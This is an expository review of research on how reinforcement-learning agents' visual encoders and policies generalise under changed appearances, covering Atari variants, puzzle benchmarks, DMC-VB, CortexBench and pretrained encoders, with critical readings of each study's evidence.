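Comparing the agents with people is also complicated here because people saw the games in colour, while the PPO agents received greyscale images, in which a recolouring changes only the brightness. In the usual conversion, pure red is only about 30 per cent as bright as white. The agent's boxer is normally white and its opponent black, so turning the agent's boxer red makes the two look more alike in greyscale. Training an agent on the red version would show how much this matters. Delfosse and colleagues ran such a check for Freeway in the first HackAtari study. PPO scored 31.4 on the original game, 24.6 when all the cars had one colour, and 32.7 on the one-colour version after training on it, so the recolouring did not hide anything important.

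### Agents that start from objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw image. Object masks keep the objects and blank out the background, while binary masks show only where the objects are. The table compares PPO agents given raw images, object masks or binary masks.

| Variation | Raw pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
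| Boxing, agent's boxer red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong, opponent frozen | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway, cars parked | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 1,656 → 0 | 732 → 0 |

Recolouring barely affected agents with binary masks, because a binary mask contains no colour. This robustness comes from the design of the input, not from anything the agents learned. The tool that supplies object descriptions in this line of work can also read them directly from the game's memory, so recolouring does not make objects harder to find. A robot with a camera would need a detector that works on images, and recolouring might cause errors in the detector instead of the policy. The SCoBot researchers tested part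 of this problem by making their detector miss 5 per cent of objects and adding errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Performance dropped noticeably in only one of the nine games, Kangaroo.

Object-based input helped much less when the gameplay changed. When the cars were parked, agents using either kind of mask never crossed the road. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games in the human study, but they too failed on many gameplay changes. An agent can know where the objects are without knowing which of them matter, as the first SCoBot in Pong had already shown.

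### Whether the title's claim holds

The paper's title is broader than its claim. Blüml and colleagues define intelligence in a footnote as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications of this kind of task. Even this narrower comparison with people is open to several objections.

Removing enemies changes which situations the agent meets, and sometimes where its points come from. According to the manual, the aim of Kangaroo is to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that stays there and punches is maximising its reward. Without monkeys, it loses that source of points, and it has never practised climbing. The Seaquest agents likewise earned most of their points by shooting enemies. Their scores of zero show that they had not learned another way to play, which is a real limitation but only weak evidence that they relied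 on a misleading visual cue.

A game that is easier for people can be harder for a learning algorithm. In the first HackAtari study, PPO agents trained for 10 million frames on Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts still scored 0, probably because they almost never climbed high enough to find a reward. The same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels, where people scored 50,000. But in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, retraining raised PPO's score from 456 to 2,228, close to its 2,312 on the original. A test that people find easy is most convincing when an agent trained on the variation also does well, as in Pong.

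Each agent had also trained on only one version of its game. Nothing in that training showed that the maze could change, just as nothing in the CoinRun agents' training showed that the coin could move. The results are therefore stronger evidence about training on a single fixed game than about deep reinforcement learning in general.

People know from experience what cars and ladders are, and that a boxer in a different shirt is still the same boxer. Participants also read a description of the game, and the sample page for Freeway included the fact that the cars would be stopped. They always played the variation last, after more practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks were fixed. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to practice and instructions. Blüml and colleagues partly accept the point about experience, since they argue that agents need more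 of the assumptions people bring to a task.

The percentages can also mislead, because most participants were beginners with little skill to lose. In Pong, they scored only 5.4 points above random play on the original and 8.4 on the variation, which counts as a 55 per cent improvement. In Boxing, they averaged −2.75 on the original and −0.93 with the red boxer. Both scores are slightly worse than random play, but the formula still gives a 53 per cent improvement.

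These objections weaken the comparison with human intelligence more than they weaken the evidence that the agents are brittle. In Boxing, agents that had beaten their opponent by more than 90 points lost to it after a colour change, and neither missing rewards nor the participants' experience can explain that loss.

### Rebuilt games and general-purpose models

The Darmstadt group has since rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). The games run on a graphics processor, and researchers can change features that the original console memory doesn't expose, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour. The researchers trained PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested it on altered versions. Scores fell on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones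 and some that changed sprites without affecting gameplay.

The *JAXtari* paper interprets such drops more cautiously than the 2025 study. It acknowledges that some modifications change the objective, difficulty or best policy, and recommends reporting results separately for visual changes, dynamics changes, reward changes and simplifications. It also suggests using the altered games to test whether multimodal models' general knowledge helps them adapt.

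These models did not learn Pong from millions of games against one opponent, so they are less likely to copy its paddle. But they still play poorly. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 unaltered Atari games, pausing the game while each model chose its actions. PPO agents trained for a single game ranked first on 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was visible in a frame, but at most 69 per cent of questions about how things were moving. Stronger models have been released since then.

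*Odysseus* (2026) combines the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model on five levels of *Super Mario Land*. The trained model also improved on unseen levels and on another game, *Super Mario Bros.* The two games differ in both level design and graphics, so the result doesn't isolate visual generalisation.

Altered games will be informative about general-purpose models only where the models play the originals well. In *VS-Bench* (2025), many vision-language models failed to score a point against Pong's built-in opponent. Freezing that opponent's paddle would reveal little about these models because they already play so poorly.

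## Sliding Puzzles Gym, DMC-VB and latent-space analysis: measuring the encoder itself

When the Atari agents began losing at Boxing after a colour change, their scores could not show whether the encoder or the policy head had failed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by making the images harder to interpret while keeping the underlying task the same, by training policies on the same recordings with different encoders, and by measuring the features directly. The last approach resembles the feature inspection in CoinRun, but uses statistics instead of a researcher's interpretation of each feature.

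### A puzzle with photographs on its tiles

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) adapts the sliding-tile puzzle to vary only the visual difficulty. A three-by-three grid holds eight tiles and a gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until all are in their proper places. Each tile carries a piece of a photograph instead of a number. The agent sees the scrambled photograph at 84 by 84 pixels and chooses among four moves. Each valid move incurs a penalty that grows with the tiles' total distance from their proper places. The agent loses 1 point for an impossible move and earns 1 point for solving the puzzle.

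Before training, Sliding Puzzles Gym draws a pool of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and each episode uses one picture from the pool. Enlarging the pool does not change the puzzle's 181,440 solvable arrangements, its moves or its rewards. For a given arrangement, an ideal encoder would produce the same list of tile positions whatever the picture, so the policy head would face the same problem however large the pool was. The agent can't learn to ignore the pictures, as it can the video backgrounds in DMControl, because they are the only clue to where each tile belongs.

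De Oliveira and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and DreamerV3 agents, some with extra methods meant to improve the encoder. They ran each combination five times for up to 10 million steps. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, before an agent solved 80 per cent of its puzzles.

| Agent | Addition | 1 picture | 5 pictures | 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
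| SAC + RAD | Random greyscale and swapped colour channels | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| SAC + AE | Reconstructs the image from the features | 0.42 | 1.04 | 2.03 |
| SAC + CURL | Matches the features of two altered copies | 0.46 | 1.56 | 5.24 |
| SAC + SPR | Predicts the features of later images | 2.09 | 3.68 | Not reached |
| DreamerV3 | None | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction removed | 1.13 | 1.79 | 2.57 |
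| PPO | None | 1.75 | 7.80 | 9.73 |
| PPO | Encoder pretrained on other pictures | 1.34 | 7.03 | 9.70 |

Altering colours was the only addition that helped SAC learn faster, while the more elaborate methods slowed it down. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that those methods rely on assumptions that fail here. SPR, for example, works best when features change smoothly from one step to the next, but moving a tile changes the picture abruptly. The researchers used standard settings with little tuning, so some of the methods may perform better with more. The results for another method, DBC, conflict. With ten pictures, it reaches 80 per cent success after 2.13 million steps in the main table, but never reaches that level in the appendix.

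### Results as the pool grows

All three basic agents eventually failed as the pool grew. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each agent solved at the end of training, with pictures from its own pool.

| Pictures in the pool | PPO | SAC | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| 30 | – | 47 | 99 |
| 50 | – | 7 | 87 |
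| 100 | – | – | 29 |

SAC probably learned the pictures largely one by one. It needed 0.33 million training steps for a single picture, and about 0.18, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.31 million steps per picture with pools of 5, 10, 20 and 30. The early drop probably occurred because an agent needs to learn the rules of the puzzle only once. An agent that had found a general way to read pictures would need very few extra steps for each new one, but SAC's steps per picture rose again with pools larger than 10.

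Tests on new pictures support this. After training on 20 pictures, SAC solved 98 per cent of puzzles with those pictures and none with unseen ones. No version of PPO or SAC averaged more than 1.3 per cent on unseen pictures, and the few successes probably came from puzzles that started almost solved. In the main text, the researchers extend this finding to DreamerV3 and to pools of 100 pictures, but according to the appendix, they did not compute these scores for DreamerV3, the only agent with reported results for 100 pictures.

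This test requires more than tolerance of a new appearance. An agent can memorise where each piece of a familiar picture belongs, but with a new picture it has to work this out, for example by matching edges or recognising that sky belongs at the top. Training on a small pool of pictures doesn't require that skill. The agent could therefore fail to place the pieces of a new photograph correctly even if its encoder described every piece accurately.

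De Oliveira and colleagues also tested agents on training pictures altered in ways such as cropping, shifting and inverting the colours. SAC with RAD solved 62 per cent of these puzzles after training on one picture and 30 per cent after training on ten, although it solved every unaltered puzzle in both cases. In KAGE-Bench, by contrast, training on more backgrounds made agents more robust. The results may differ because the KAGE-Bench agents could learn to ignore the background, whereas the puzzle agents had to remember more detail with every picture.

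### Reading tile positions from the features

De Oliveira and colleagues tested the encoders directly with linear probes. They froze each trained encoder and trained a single-layer classifier to predict the tile arrangement from its features. For SAC, the probe's accuracy was 100 per cent with a pool of one picture, 93 per cent with ten and 56 per cent with fifty. Across agents and pool sizes, higher accuracy correlated with faster learning (−0.81 between accuracy and training steps).

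This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger pool both lowers the probe's accuracy and lengthens training. Comparing agents with similar accuracy is more informative. SAC + SB, in the table below, trains the encoder to predict rewards and the next step's features.

| Agent | Pictures | Probe accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 20 | 81 | 98 |
| SAC + SB | 10 | 82 | 3 |
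| SAC + AE | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| PPO | 10 | 88 | 47 |

In both pairs, tile positions were about equally easy to read from the two agents' features, yet one agent solved nearly all its puzzles and the other did not, so the amount of readable information can't fully explain the difference in performance. Some agents may have lost positions that mattered more for choosing moves, or their policies may have used the features poorly.

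### DMC-VB: the same recordings for every encoder

Encoders that learn during reinforcement learning also differ in the data they see, because a better agent reaches different situations. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) removes this difference by using data recorded in advance. It covers three DMControl tasks (walker walk, cheetah run and humanoid walk) and seven mazes in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal. Each recording includes the image and the simulator's underlying state. The demonstrators ranged from random to expert, and each dataset has a million steps.

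Each of the three DMControl tasks comes without distractors, with static distractors or with moving ones. The distractors change the robot's colour, the camera and the background, which shows tumbling objects. Policies train with distractors and are tested on new examples of the same kind, so the benchmark measures how well they learn despite distractions rather than how well they transfer to an unfamiliar kind of change.

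Training has two stages. First, the researchers train an encoder φ with one of several methods. They then freeze it and train a policy head π to imitate the recorded actions by reducing

loss = ‖π(φ(o)) − a‖².

For comparison, they also train the encoder and head together on this loss, and train another policy on the underlying state to estimate how well a policy could perform with a perfect encoder. The table gives average returns after training on expert recordings.

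| Encoder training | Walker, plain | Walker, moving | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, moving | Humanoid, plain | Humanoid, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy receives the state) | 960 | 960 | 890 | 890 | 780 | 780 |
| Together with the head | 948 | 913 | 861 | 329 | 587 | 82 |
| Predict the action between two images | 947 | 883 | 824 | 250 | 428 | 61 |
| Predict the state | 954 | 886 | 888 | 326 | 116 | 45 |
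| Reconstruct the image | 932 | 294 | 543 | 228 | 57 | 13 |
| DINO, pretrained on photographs | 594 | 33 | 254 | 120 | 36 | 9 |
| Predict the next features | 59 | 33 | 155 | 13 | 24 | 2 |

Pretraining the encoder did not clearly help here, and in the mazes it made results worse. On walker with moving distractors, two of the methods scored below the random demonstrator's average of 40. Offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards, never clearly outperformed imitation learning.

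Comparing an encoder trained to predict actions with one trained to reconstruct images gives good evidence of an encoder failure. Both encoders were frozen, and both heads had the same design and learned from the same recordings. On walker, the two scored about the same in the plain scene, but with moving distractors the action-prediction encoder scored 883 and the reconstruction encoder 294. Ortiz and colleagues then trained decoders to recover the image and the state from each frozen encoder's features. The reconstruction encoder kept the most information about the image but preserved the state poorly. The encoders trained to predict or imitate actions preserved the state better but discarded the background and the robot's colour.

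Perception accounts for only part of the shortfall. With moving distractors, policies that imitated the expert humanoid scored 82, while those that imitated a demonstrator about half as good scored 238. On cheetah, the corresponding scores were 329 and 417. Ortiz and colleagues think the weaker demonstrators' recordings cover more situations, so a mistake is less likely to leave the policy in one it hasn't seen. A visual error may cause the first mistake, but the score then gets much worse because the policy can't recover.

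Pretraining did help when expert data was scarce. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on a large set of mediocre recordings and the heads on only 20 expert episodes. The resulting policies performed better than ones trained on the 20 episodes alone, especially with distractors. The same recordings made performance worse when they were added to the imitation data instead.

### How features move when only appearance changes

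A more direct approach is to change a scene's appearance and measure how the encoder's features change. Zelezetsky and colleagues did this with a small platform game. They trained an encoder with one fixed appearance, froze it and collected two sets of features. For the first set, the agent's position and the layout varied while the appearance stayed the same. For the second, they kept the state fixed and changed the background, added figures that resembled the agent, or redrew the agent.

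Each image gives 256 features, which the researchers summarised using principal component analysis. If there were only two features, and they usually rose and fell together, the images plotted as points would form a long, thin cloud. The first principal direction would run along the cloud, where the points are most spread out, and the second would run across it at a right angle. With 256 features there are 256 such directions, ordered by the variance λ of the points along each one. In the platform game, the first direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in training, and the first ten together accounted for more than 88 per cent.

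The researchers then measured how far the average features moved along each training direction i, a distance written Δμᵢ. The share of the movement along the first ten directions is

share = (Δμ₁² + … + Δμ₁₀²) / (Δμ₁² + … + Δμ₂₅₆²).

The share was 87.5 per cent for new backgrounds, 96.1 per cent for lookalike figures and 85.2 per cent for changes to the agent. About 99 per cent or more of the change in the spread of the features was along those ten directions. The main directions of variation under the new appearances also lined up closely with those from training. The pattern was similar in five Procgen games, although new Procgen levels change the layout as well as the appearance.

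Zelezetsky and colleagues infer that the failure is often in the policy head. In new scenes, the features move along familiar directions but reach values that were rare in its training data, so the head has to extrapolate. If the features had moved in entirely new directions, the encoder would have needed to change.

### Whether this shows that the head is at fault

The measurements are consistent with a failure of the head, but they don't rule out a failure of the encoder. Suppose a single feature gives the agent's position plus an amount that depends on the background:

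feature = position + background effect.

During training the background effect is always 0. In front of a purple wall it is 5, so an agent at position 3 produces a feature of 8, and the head acts as if the agent were at position 8. If the wall is always purple, a retrained head can learn to subtract 5, so the fault lies with the original head. But if some episodes have purple walls and others have the original walls, a feature of 8 could mean position 3 or position 8. No head could distinguish the two from that feature alone, so the encoder is at fault. In both cases, the purple wall shifts the feature only along a direction that training already used.

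Zelezetsky and colleagues acknowledge that one principal direction can mix task information with irrelevant appearance. Their second set of features can't show how much this matters, because the state never varied within it. They would have needed to vary the state and the appearance together to find out whether position was still recoverable.

However, inverting all the colours, or changing the background, figures and agent together, moved features partly outside the main training directions. In tests with videos behind two DMControl tasks, the first ten directions still contained 94 to 98 per cent of the average movement for encoders trained on the task, even at the hardest setting. For DINOv2, a frozen encoder pretrained on photographs, the pattern held for mild shifts, but strong ones moved the features increasingly outside those directions.

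The argument for blaming the head is therefore stronger for mild to moderate shifts and encoders trained on the task than for severe shifts and general-purpose encoders. But movement in a new direction doesn't prove that the encoder has lost information, because the position could still be recoverable alongside a new signal for the background.

### Training the policy with noisy features

Zelezetsky and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method called Latent Space Perturbation (LSP). It adds random noise to the features z along the main training directions:

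noisy features = z + Σ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ.

Here vᵢ is a principal direction, √λᵢ is the normal spread of the features along it, εᵢ is a random number and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. With p = 0.9, the noise is typically nine tenths of the normal spread. The policy learns to act well despite this noise, without any changes to the training images. In the platform game, performance was best with p around 0.9, and LSP raised the peak return by up to 20 per cent.

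In Procgen, PPO with LSP finished with higher rewards than plain PPO in all five games tested and had smaller generalisation gaps. It did best in BigFish, while another method, CTRL, was clearly ahead in Heist. In RL-ViGen, LSP helped SAC on both the door and lifting tasks. The improvement was substantial on lifting, where plain SAC's test performance declined after an early peak.

These gains show that noise in the features can improve robustness, but they are only indirect evidence about the head. The published training procedure doesn't freeze the encoder while the noise is present, so the encoder may have adapted too. The researchers also tuned the noise strength and schedule separately for each Procgen game, which plain PPO did not need or receive. In Procgen and on the door task, they added noise along only one direction, so the gains don't depend on adding noise along all ten.

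Adding equal noise to all the features made agents worse than adding none. Zelezetsky and colleagues conclude that LSP works because of its choice of directions. However, equal noise also overwhelms features that normally vary little, so the size of the noise may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would add noise along random directions, scaled to how much the features normally vary along each one.

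### What actor and critic encoders retain

An encoder can also preserve too much information, such as which training level the agent is in. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Procgen by comparing agents whose actor and critic share an encoder with agents whose actor and critic have separate encoders. The critic needs to predict future reward, which often depends on what lies ahead in a particular level, while the actor only needs to choose the next action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that when the critic dominates training, a shared encoder may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions.

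Garcin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. An overfitted actor might learn to identify level 1 by its three objects and to reject the triangle in that level. This shortcut works in training but fails when a new level also has three objects.

They measured this dependence with mutual information I(Z; L), which is how much knowing the features Z reduces uncertainty about the level L. It is zero if the features contain no information about the level, and its maximum with 200 equally likely levels is ln 200, or about 5.3. The table shows how four kinds of information change when PPO has separate encoders instead of a shared one.

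| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two images | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate encoders, the actor's features contained more information about actions and less about the level, while the critic's contained more about the level and about what comes next. Agents with separate encoders scored higher than agents with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters, so the benefit did not come simply from a larger network.

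Garcin and colleagues link level information to the generalisation gap with an upper bound:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / number of training levels) × I(Z; L) ),

where Z is the actor's features and no return is larger in size than D/2. If the actor's features contain no level information, the gap can't be positive. For a game with returns from 0 to 10, D is 20, so features that identify all 200 levels perfectly give a bound of about 4.6 points. This is a ceiling, not a prediction, and an agent with such features might still have a small gap.

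The experiments show why level information can't replace a test score. PPO's actor extracted 65 per cent of the level information in the images with a shared encoder and 52 per cent with separate encoders. For PPG, a related algorithm that also trains the actor's encoder to predict reward, the figure rose from 70 to 76 per cent, yet PPG performed better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to PPG's larger and more varied batches of data, which favour information useful in every level. Data augmentation also improved scores on both training and new levels without much change in any of the four measures.

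Features can also gain information without any change in how the encoder works. When PPO had separate encoders for the actor and critic, the actor's features contained 37 per cent more information about future reward, but its encoder extracted almost the same share of the information in the images (90 per cent against 89). The critic had influenced the policy, so the agent visited scenes that contained more information about future reward. Researchers therefore need to measure the information in the images as well as in the features before crediting the encoder.

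### Separating the encoder from the head

Each of these measurements adds something that a test score leaves out, but none of them alone shows why an agent fails.

| Measurement | What it adds to a test score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or state decoder | Whether task information is recoverable from the features | Whether the policy uses it |
| New head on a frozen encoder | Whether the features are good enough for control | Whether the original head could use them |
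| Movement along principal directions | How a change of appearance displaces the features | Whether the state is still recoverable |
| Information about the training level | Whether the features could support memorisation | Whether the policy relies on it |

The first gap also matters in practice. The maze-solving mouse's encoder represented the cheese's location even when the mouse ignored it, so probing the encoder alone would not have revealed the failure.

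A more decisive experiment would start with an agent that has already failed in new scenes. The researcher would freeze its encoder and train only a new head on a mix of many appearances. If the new head succeeded, the features must have contained enough information, and the original head was at fault. If it failed, but a new head could learn the original scene with the same amount of training, the encoder would be the likelier cause. The mix matters because, as with the purple wall, a head trained on only one new background could correct for a constant shift in the features that would be ambiguous across several backgrounds.

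DMC-VB comes closest to this design because it trains new heads on frozen encoders. In its walker tests, the image-reconstruction encoder was clearly at fault. But the encoders had been trained with distractors and did not come from agents that had failed in a new scene. Zelezetsky and colleagues studied such agents but did not retrain the head alone. Their explanation is plausible for mild shifts but still needs that test.

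## CortexBench and frozen pretrained encoders

To test whether one set of visual features can serve many environments, researchers train an encoder once on a large collection of photographs or video, freeze it, and then train a separate policy on its features in each environment. If the features don't depend on any particular scene, they should support good policies in all of the environments. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) introduced CortexBench for this purpose.

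### Seventeen tasks, mostly learned by imitation

CortexBench combines 17 tasks from seven existing suites and keeps each suite's usual training method.

| Suite | Tasks | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Adroit | Two, moving an object and turning a pen with a simulated hand | Imitation, 100 demonstrations |
| MetaWorld | Five for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | Imitation, 25 demonstrations |
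| DMControl | Five, such as walker walk | Imitation, 100 demonstrations |
| TriFinger | Two, reaching and pushing a cube with three fingers | Imitation, 100 demonstrations |
| ObjectNav | One, finding a named kind of object in an unfamiliar house | Imitation, 77,000 demonstrations |
| ImageNav | One, finding the place shown in a picture in an unfamiliar house | Reinforcement learning, 500 million steps |
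| Mobile Pick | One, driving to a cluttered surface and picking up an object | Reinforcement learning, 500 million steps |

Only two of CortexBench's 17 tasks use reinforcement learning. In the other 15, the policy learns by copying an expert. These tasks provide indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents, because a policy trained this way doesn't need features that help it predict reward.

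CortexBench measures how useful an encoder is across a wide range of tasks, rather than how well a policy withstands a visual shift. It doesn't deliberately change a scene's appearance between training and test. Agents in ImageNav and ObjectNav are tested in new houses, but a walker task looks much the same as it did in training.

### No encoder won everywhere

Majumdar and colleagues compared encoders trained in very different ways. CLIP learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. R3M and VIP learned from first-person video of people's daily activities. MVP learned from similar video and from photographs by masked autoencoding, in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image. The researchers also used masked autoencoding to train their own encoder, VC-1, on a larger mixture of 5.6 million images. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the two reinforcement-learning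 tasks in the last two columns.

| Encoder | Adroit | MetaWorld | DMControl | TriFinger | ObjectNav | ImageNav | Mobile Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 3 | 1 | 9 | 57 | 19 | 45 | 21 |
| Trained from scratch with the policy | 44 | 50 | 44 | 56 | 29 | 63 | 48 |
| CLIP | 47 | 76 | 56 | 62 | 57 | 52 | 50 |
| VIP | 54 | 90 | 73 | 67 | 26 | 49 | 7 |
| R3M | 73 | 96 | 81 | 69 | 23 | 31 | 33 |
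| MVP (large) | 53 | 88 | 69 | 74 | 55 | 68 | 65 |
| VC-1 | 59 | 89 | 67 | 72 | 60 | 70 | 63 |

R3M was best on the first three suites and among the worst on those set in houses. VC-1 had the highest mean score over the seven suites, 68.7 against 67.5 for MVP, but that lead is small compared with the uncertainty on individual suites, which reaches about five points on Adroit.

A frozen network with random weights is a useful baseline. Its features still carry some information about the image, but a pretrained encoder should beat it. R3M did not beat it on ImageNav, and VIP did not beat it on Mobile Pick. On TriFinger, the random network did as well as one trained from scratch, probably because the policy also receives the fingertip positions. Only TriFinger scores well above 57 are therefore evidence of useful vision.

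The case for pretraining is weaker on the two reinforcement-learning tasks. An encoder trained from scratch averaged 55 per cent on them, ahead of CLIP (51), R3M (32) and VIP (28). Only the masked-autoencoding encoders did better, with MVP and VC-1 both scoring 67. An agent can learn many of the features it needs from 500 million steps of experience.

The relevance and variety of the pretraining images mattered more than their number. Adding indoor walk-through videos to a base set of first-person video raised a large encoder's mean score from 63.5 to 67.1, while adding about as many images of people handling objects raised it only to 64.4. The best encoder for Mobile Pick, however, was pretrained on the set with extra object handling and no walk-throughs. It scored 68.6, compared with 63.2 for VC-1.

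### Adapting the encoder to each task

Majumdar and colleagues then adapted VC-1 in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the whole encoder along with the policy. In the second, they continued training the encoder with masked autoencoding on images from the task, then froze it again before training the policy.

| Encoder | Adroit | MetaWorld | DMControl | TriFinger | ObjectNav | ImageNav | Mobile Pick |
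|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1, frozen | 59 | 89 | 67 | 72 | 60 | 70 | 63 |
| VC-1, fine-tuned | 16 | 23 | 7 | 71 | 68 | 82 | 74 |
| VC-1, continued autoencoding | 72 | 96 | 81 | 81 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| Autoencoding on task images only | 47 | 83 | 78 | 80 | 40 | 48 | 52 |

Fine-tuning added about 11 points on both reinforcement-learning tasks, but greatly reduced scores on three of the suites with few demonstrations. The researchers think the 307-million-parameter encoder overfitted datasets of at most 50,000 frames. Continued autoencoding showed the opposite pattern. On DMControl and TriFinger, an encoder trained only on task images beat the frozen VC-1, so broad pretraining contributed little there.

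With the better adaptation method for each suite, VC-1 matched or came close to the best known results on all of them. But Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a separate encoder for each suite, which gives up the single representation that was the benchmark's goal.

### PIE-G: an encoder trained on photographs

*Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning under visual shifts. Its method, PIE-G, trains a DrQ-v2 agent on features from a small convolutional network that was trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then frozen. PIE-G also uses strong augmentation, as SVEA does, so SVEA is the fairest comparison.

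PIE-G's pretrained encoder helped only when the change of scene was severe. On DMControl-GB's video-easy test, PIE-G averaged 744 over six tasks and SVEA 748, but on video-hard PIE-G averaged 593 and SVEA 408. Yuan and colleagues report a 55 per cent improvement on video-hard, which is the average of the percentage gains on each task; PIE-G's mean return was 45 per cent higher.

They also showed each encoder the same walker pose in front of two backgrounds. The difference between the two sets of features was 51 per cent smaller for PIE-G than for SVEA, which supports the view that the improvement came from the encoder and not just from the head.

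PIE-G's encoder is not completely fixed. It contains batch normalisation, which rescales each feature:

normalised feature = (feature − mean) / standard deviation.

PIE-G keeps updating the mean and standard deviation, including during the test. If a purple wall adds 5 to a feature in every image, the mean also rises by 5 and the shift cancels out. Updating them improved results in the hardest settings, but it is a mild form of adaptation to the test scene, so the scores are not strictly zero-shot.

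Fine-tuning the encoder made PIE-G less robust. On video-hard, its return fell from 600 to 455 on walker walk and from 852 to 771 on walker stand. Fine-tuning improved CortexBench's agents in unfamiliar houses, but they had trained in 72 houses for ImageNav. PIE-G trains in only one scene, so a fine-tuned encoder can come to depend on that scene's background.

### Two studies of model-based reinforcement learning

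PIE-G is model-free, meaning it learns which actions work without predicting their effects. A model-based agent learns to predict the next features and reward, then uses these predictions to plan or practise. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) found that pretrained encoders did not help such agents.

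They tested two model-based algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on ten tasks: five from DMControl, four with a robot arm in the ManiSkill2 simulator, and one collecting objects in a building. They replaced most of each algorithm's encoder with a frozen one, such as CLIP, R3M, VC-1 or DINOv2, followed by a single trainable linear layer. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Agents trained on 80 per cent of the possible variations, such as object colours and sizes, and were tested on the other 20 per cent. In DMControl, the sizes of the robot's parts varied by up to 30 per cent, so those shifts were not purely visual.

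Encoders trained from scratch learned at least as fast as the pretrained ones in most cases and had the highest average score on unseen variations. They also beat encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain why the pretrained encoders did worse.

Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' predictions on a pendulum task. Agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicted features were only weakly related to the score (−0.22, not statistically significant). They suggest that pretraining on general images does not train an encoder to preserve the information that determines the reward. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder had low reward errors but still performed poorly.

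In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) repeated the test with stronger shifts. They trained DreamerV3 with its usual convolutional encoder, CLIP or DINOv2. They froze the pretrained encoders, fine-tuned the last quarter of their layers, or fine-tuned them completely. They trained each configuration three times per environment.

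In the ManiSkill tabletop task, a robot arm picks up household objects. The easy shift introduces unseen objects and positions, and the hard shift also changes the table from light to dark wood. In the CARLA task, from RL-ViGen, the agent trains on a highway in clear weather. The weak test shift adds cloud, fog and rain, and the strong one adds darkness with heavy fog and rain. The table shows how far return fell, with random play as zero, for the encoder trained from scratch and the pretrained configuration that lost least.

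| Shift | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, smallest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, new texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Driving, weak | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Driving, strong | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

On the dark table, both the from-scratch and the fully fine-tuned agents did worse than random play and tended to turn the arm's wrist camera away from the table. Fully fine-tuned encoders also collapsed in the strong driving test, which agrees with PIE-G's results. The last column makes pretraining look somewhat better than it is, because it shows the best of six configurations, chosen after the test.

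### Whether the results conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Schneider and colleagues varied colours during training, so a new encoder could learn from the rewards that colour was irrelevant. The test colours were new, but the encoder had already seen colour vary. In the hard tests of Jones and colleagues, the table's texture and the weather had stayed nearly constant in training, and only the pretrained encoders had seen textures and weather vary. Agents in KAGE-Bench showed a similar contrast between training on a black background and training on three colours.

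The tabletop task provides the best evidence for this reading. Under its easy shift, Jones and colleagues also found that the from-scratch encoder did best, and performance fell by an average of only 4.7 per cent across all configurations. The ranking reversed when they changed the texture but kept the same agents and simulator. Like Schneider and colleagues, they found that pretraining did not speed up learning.

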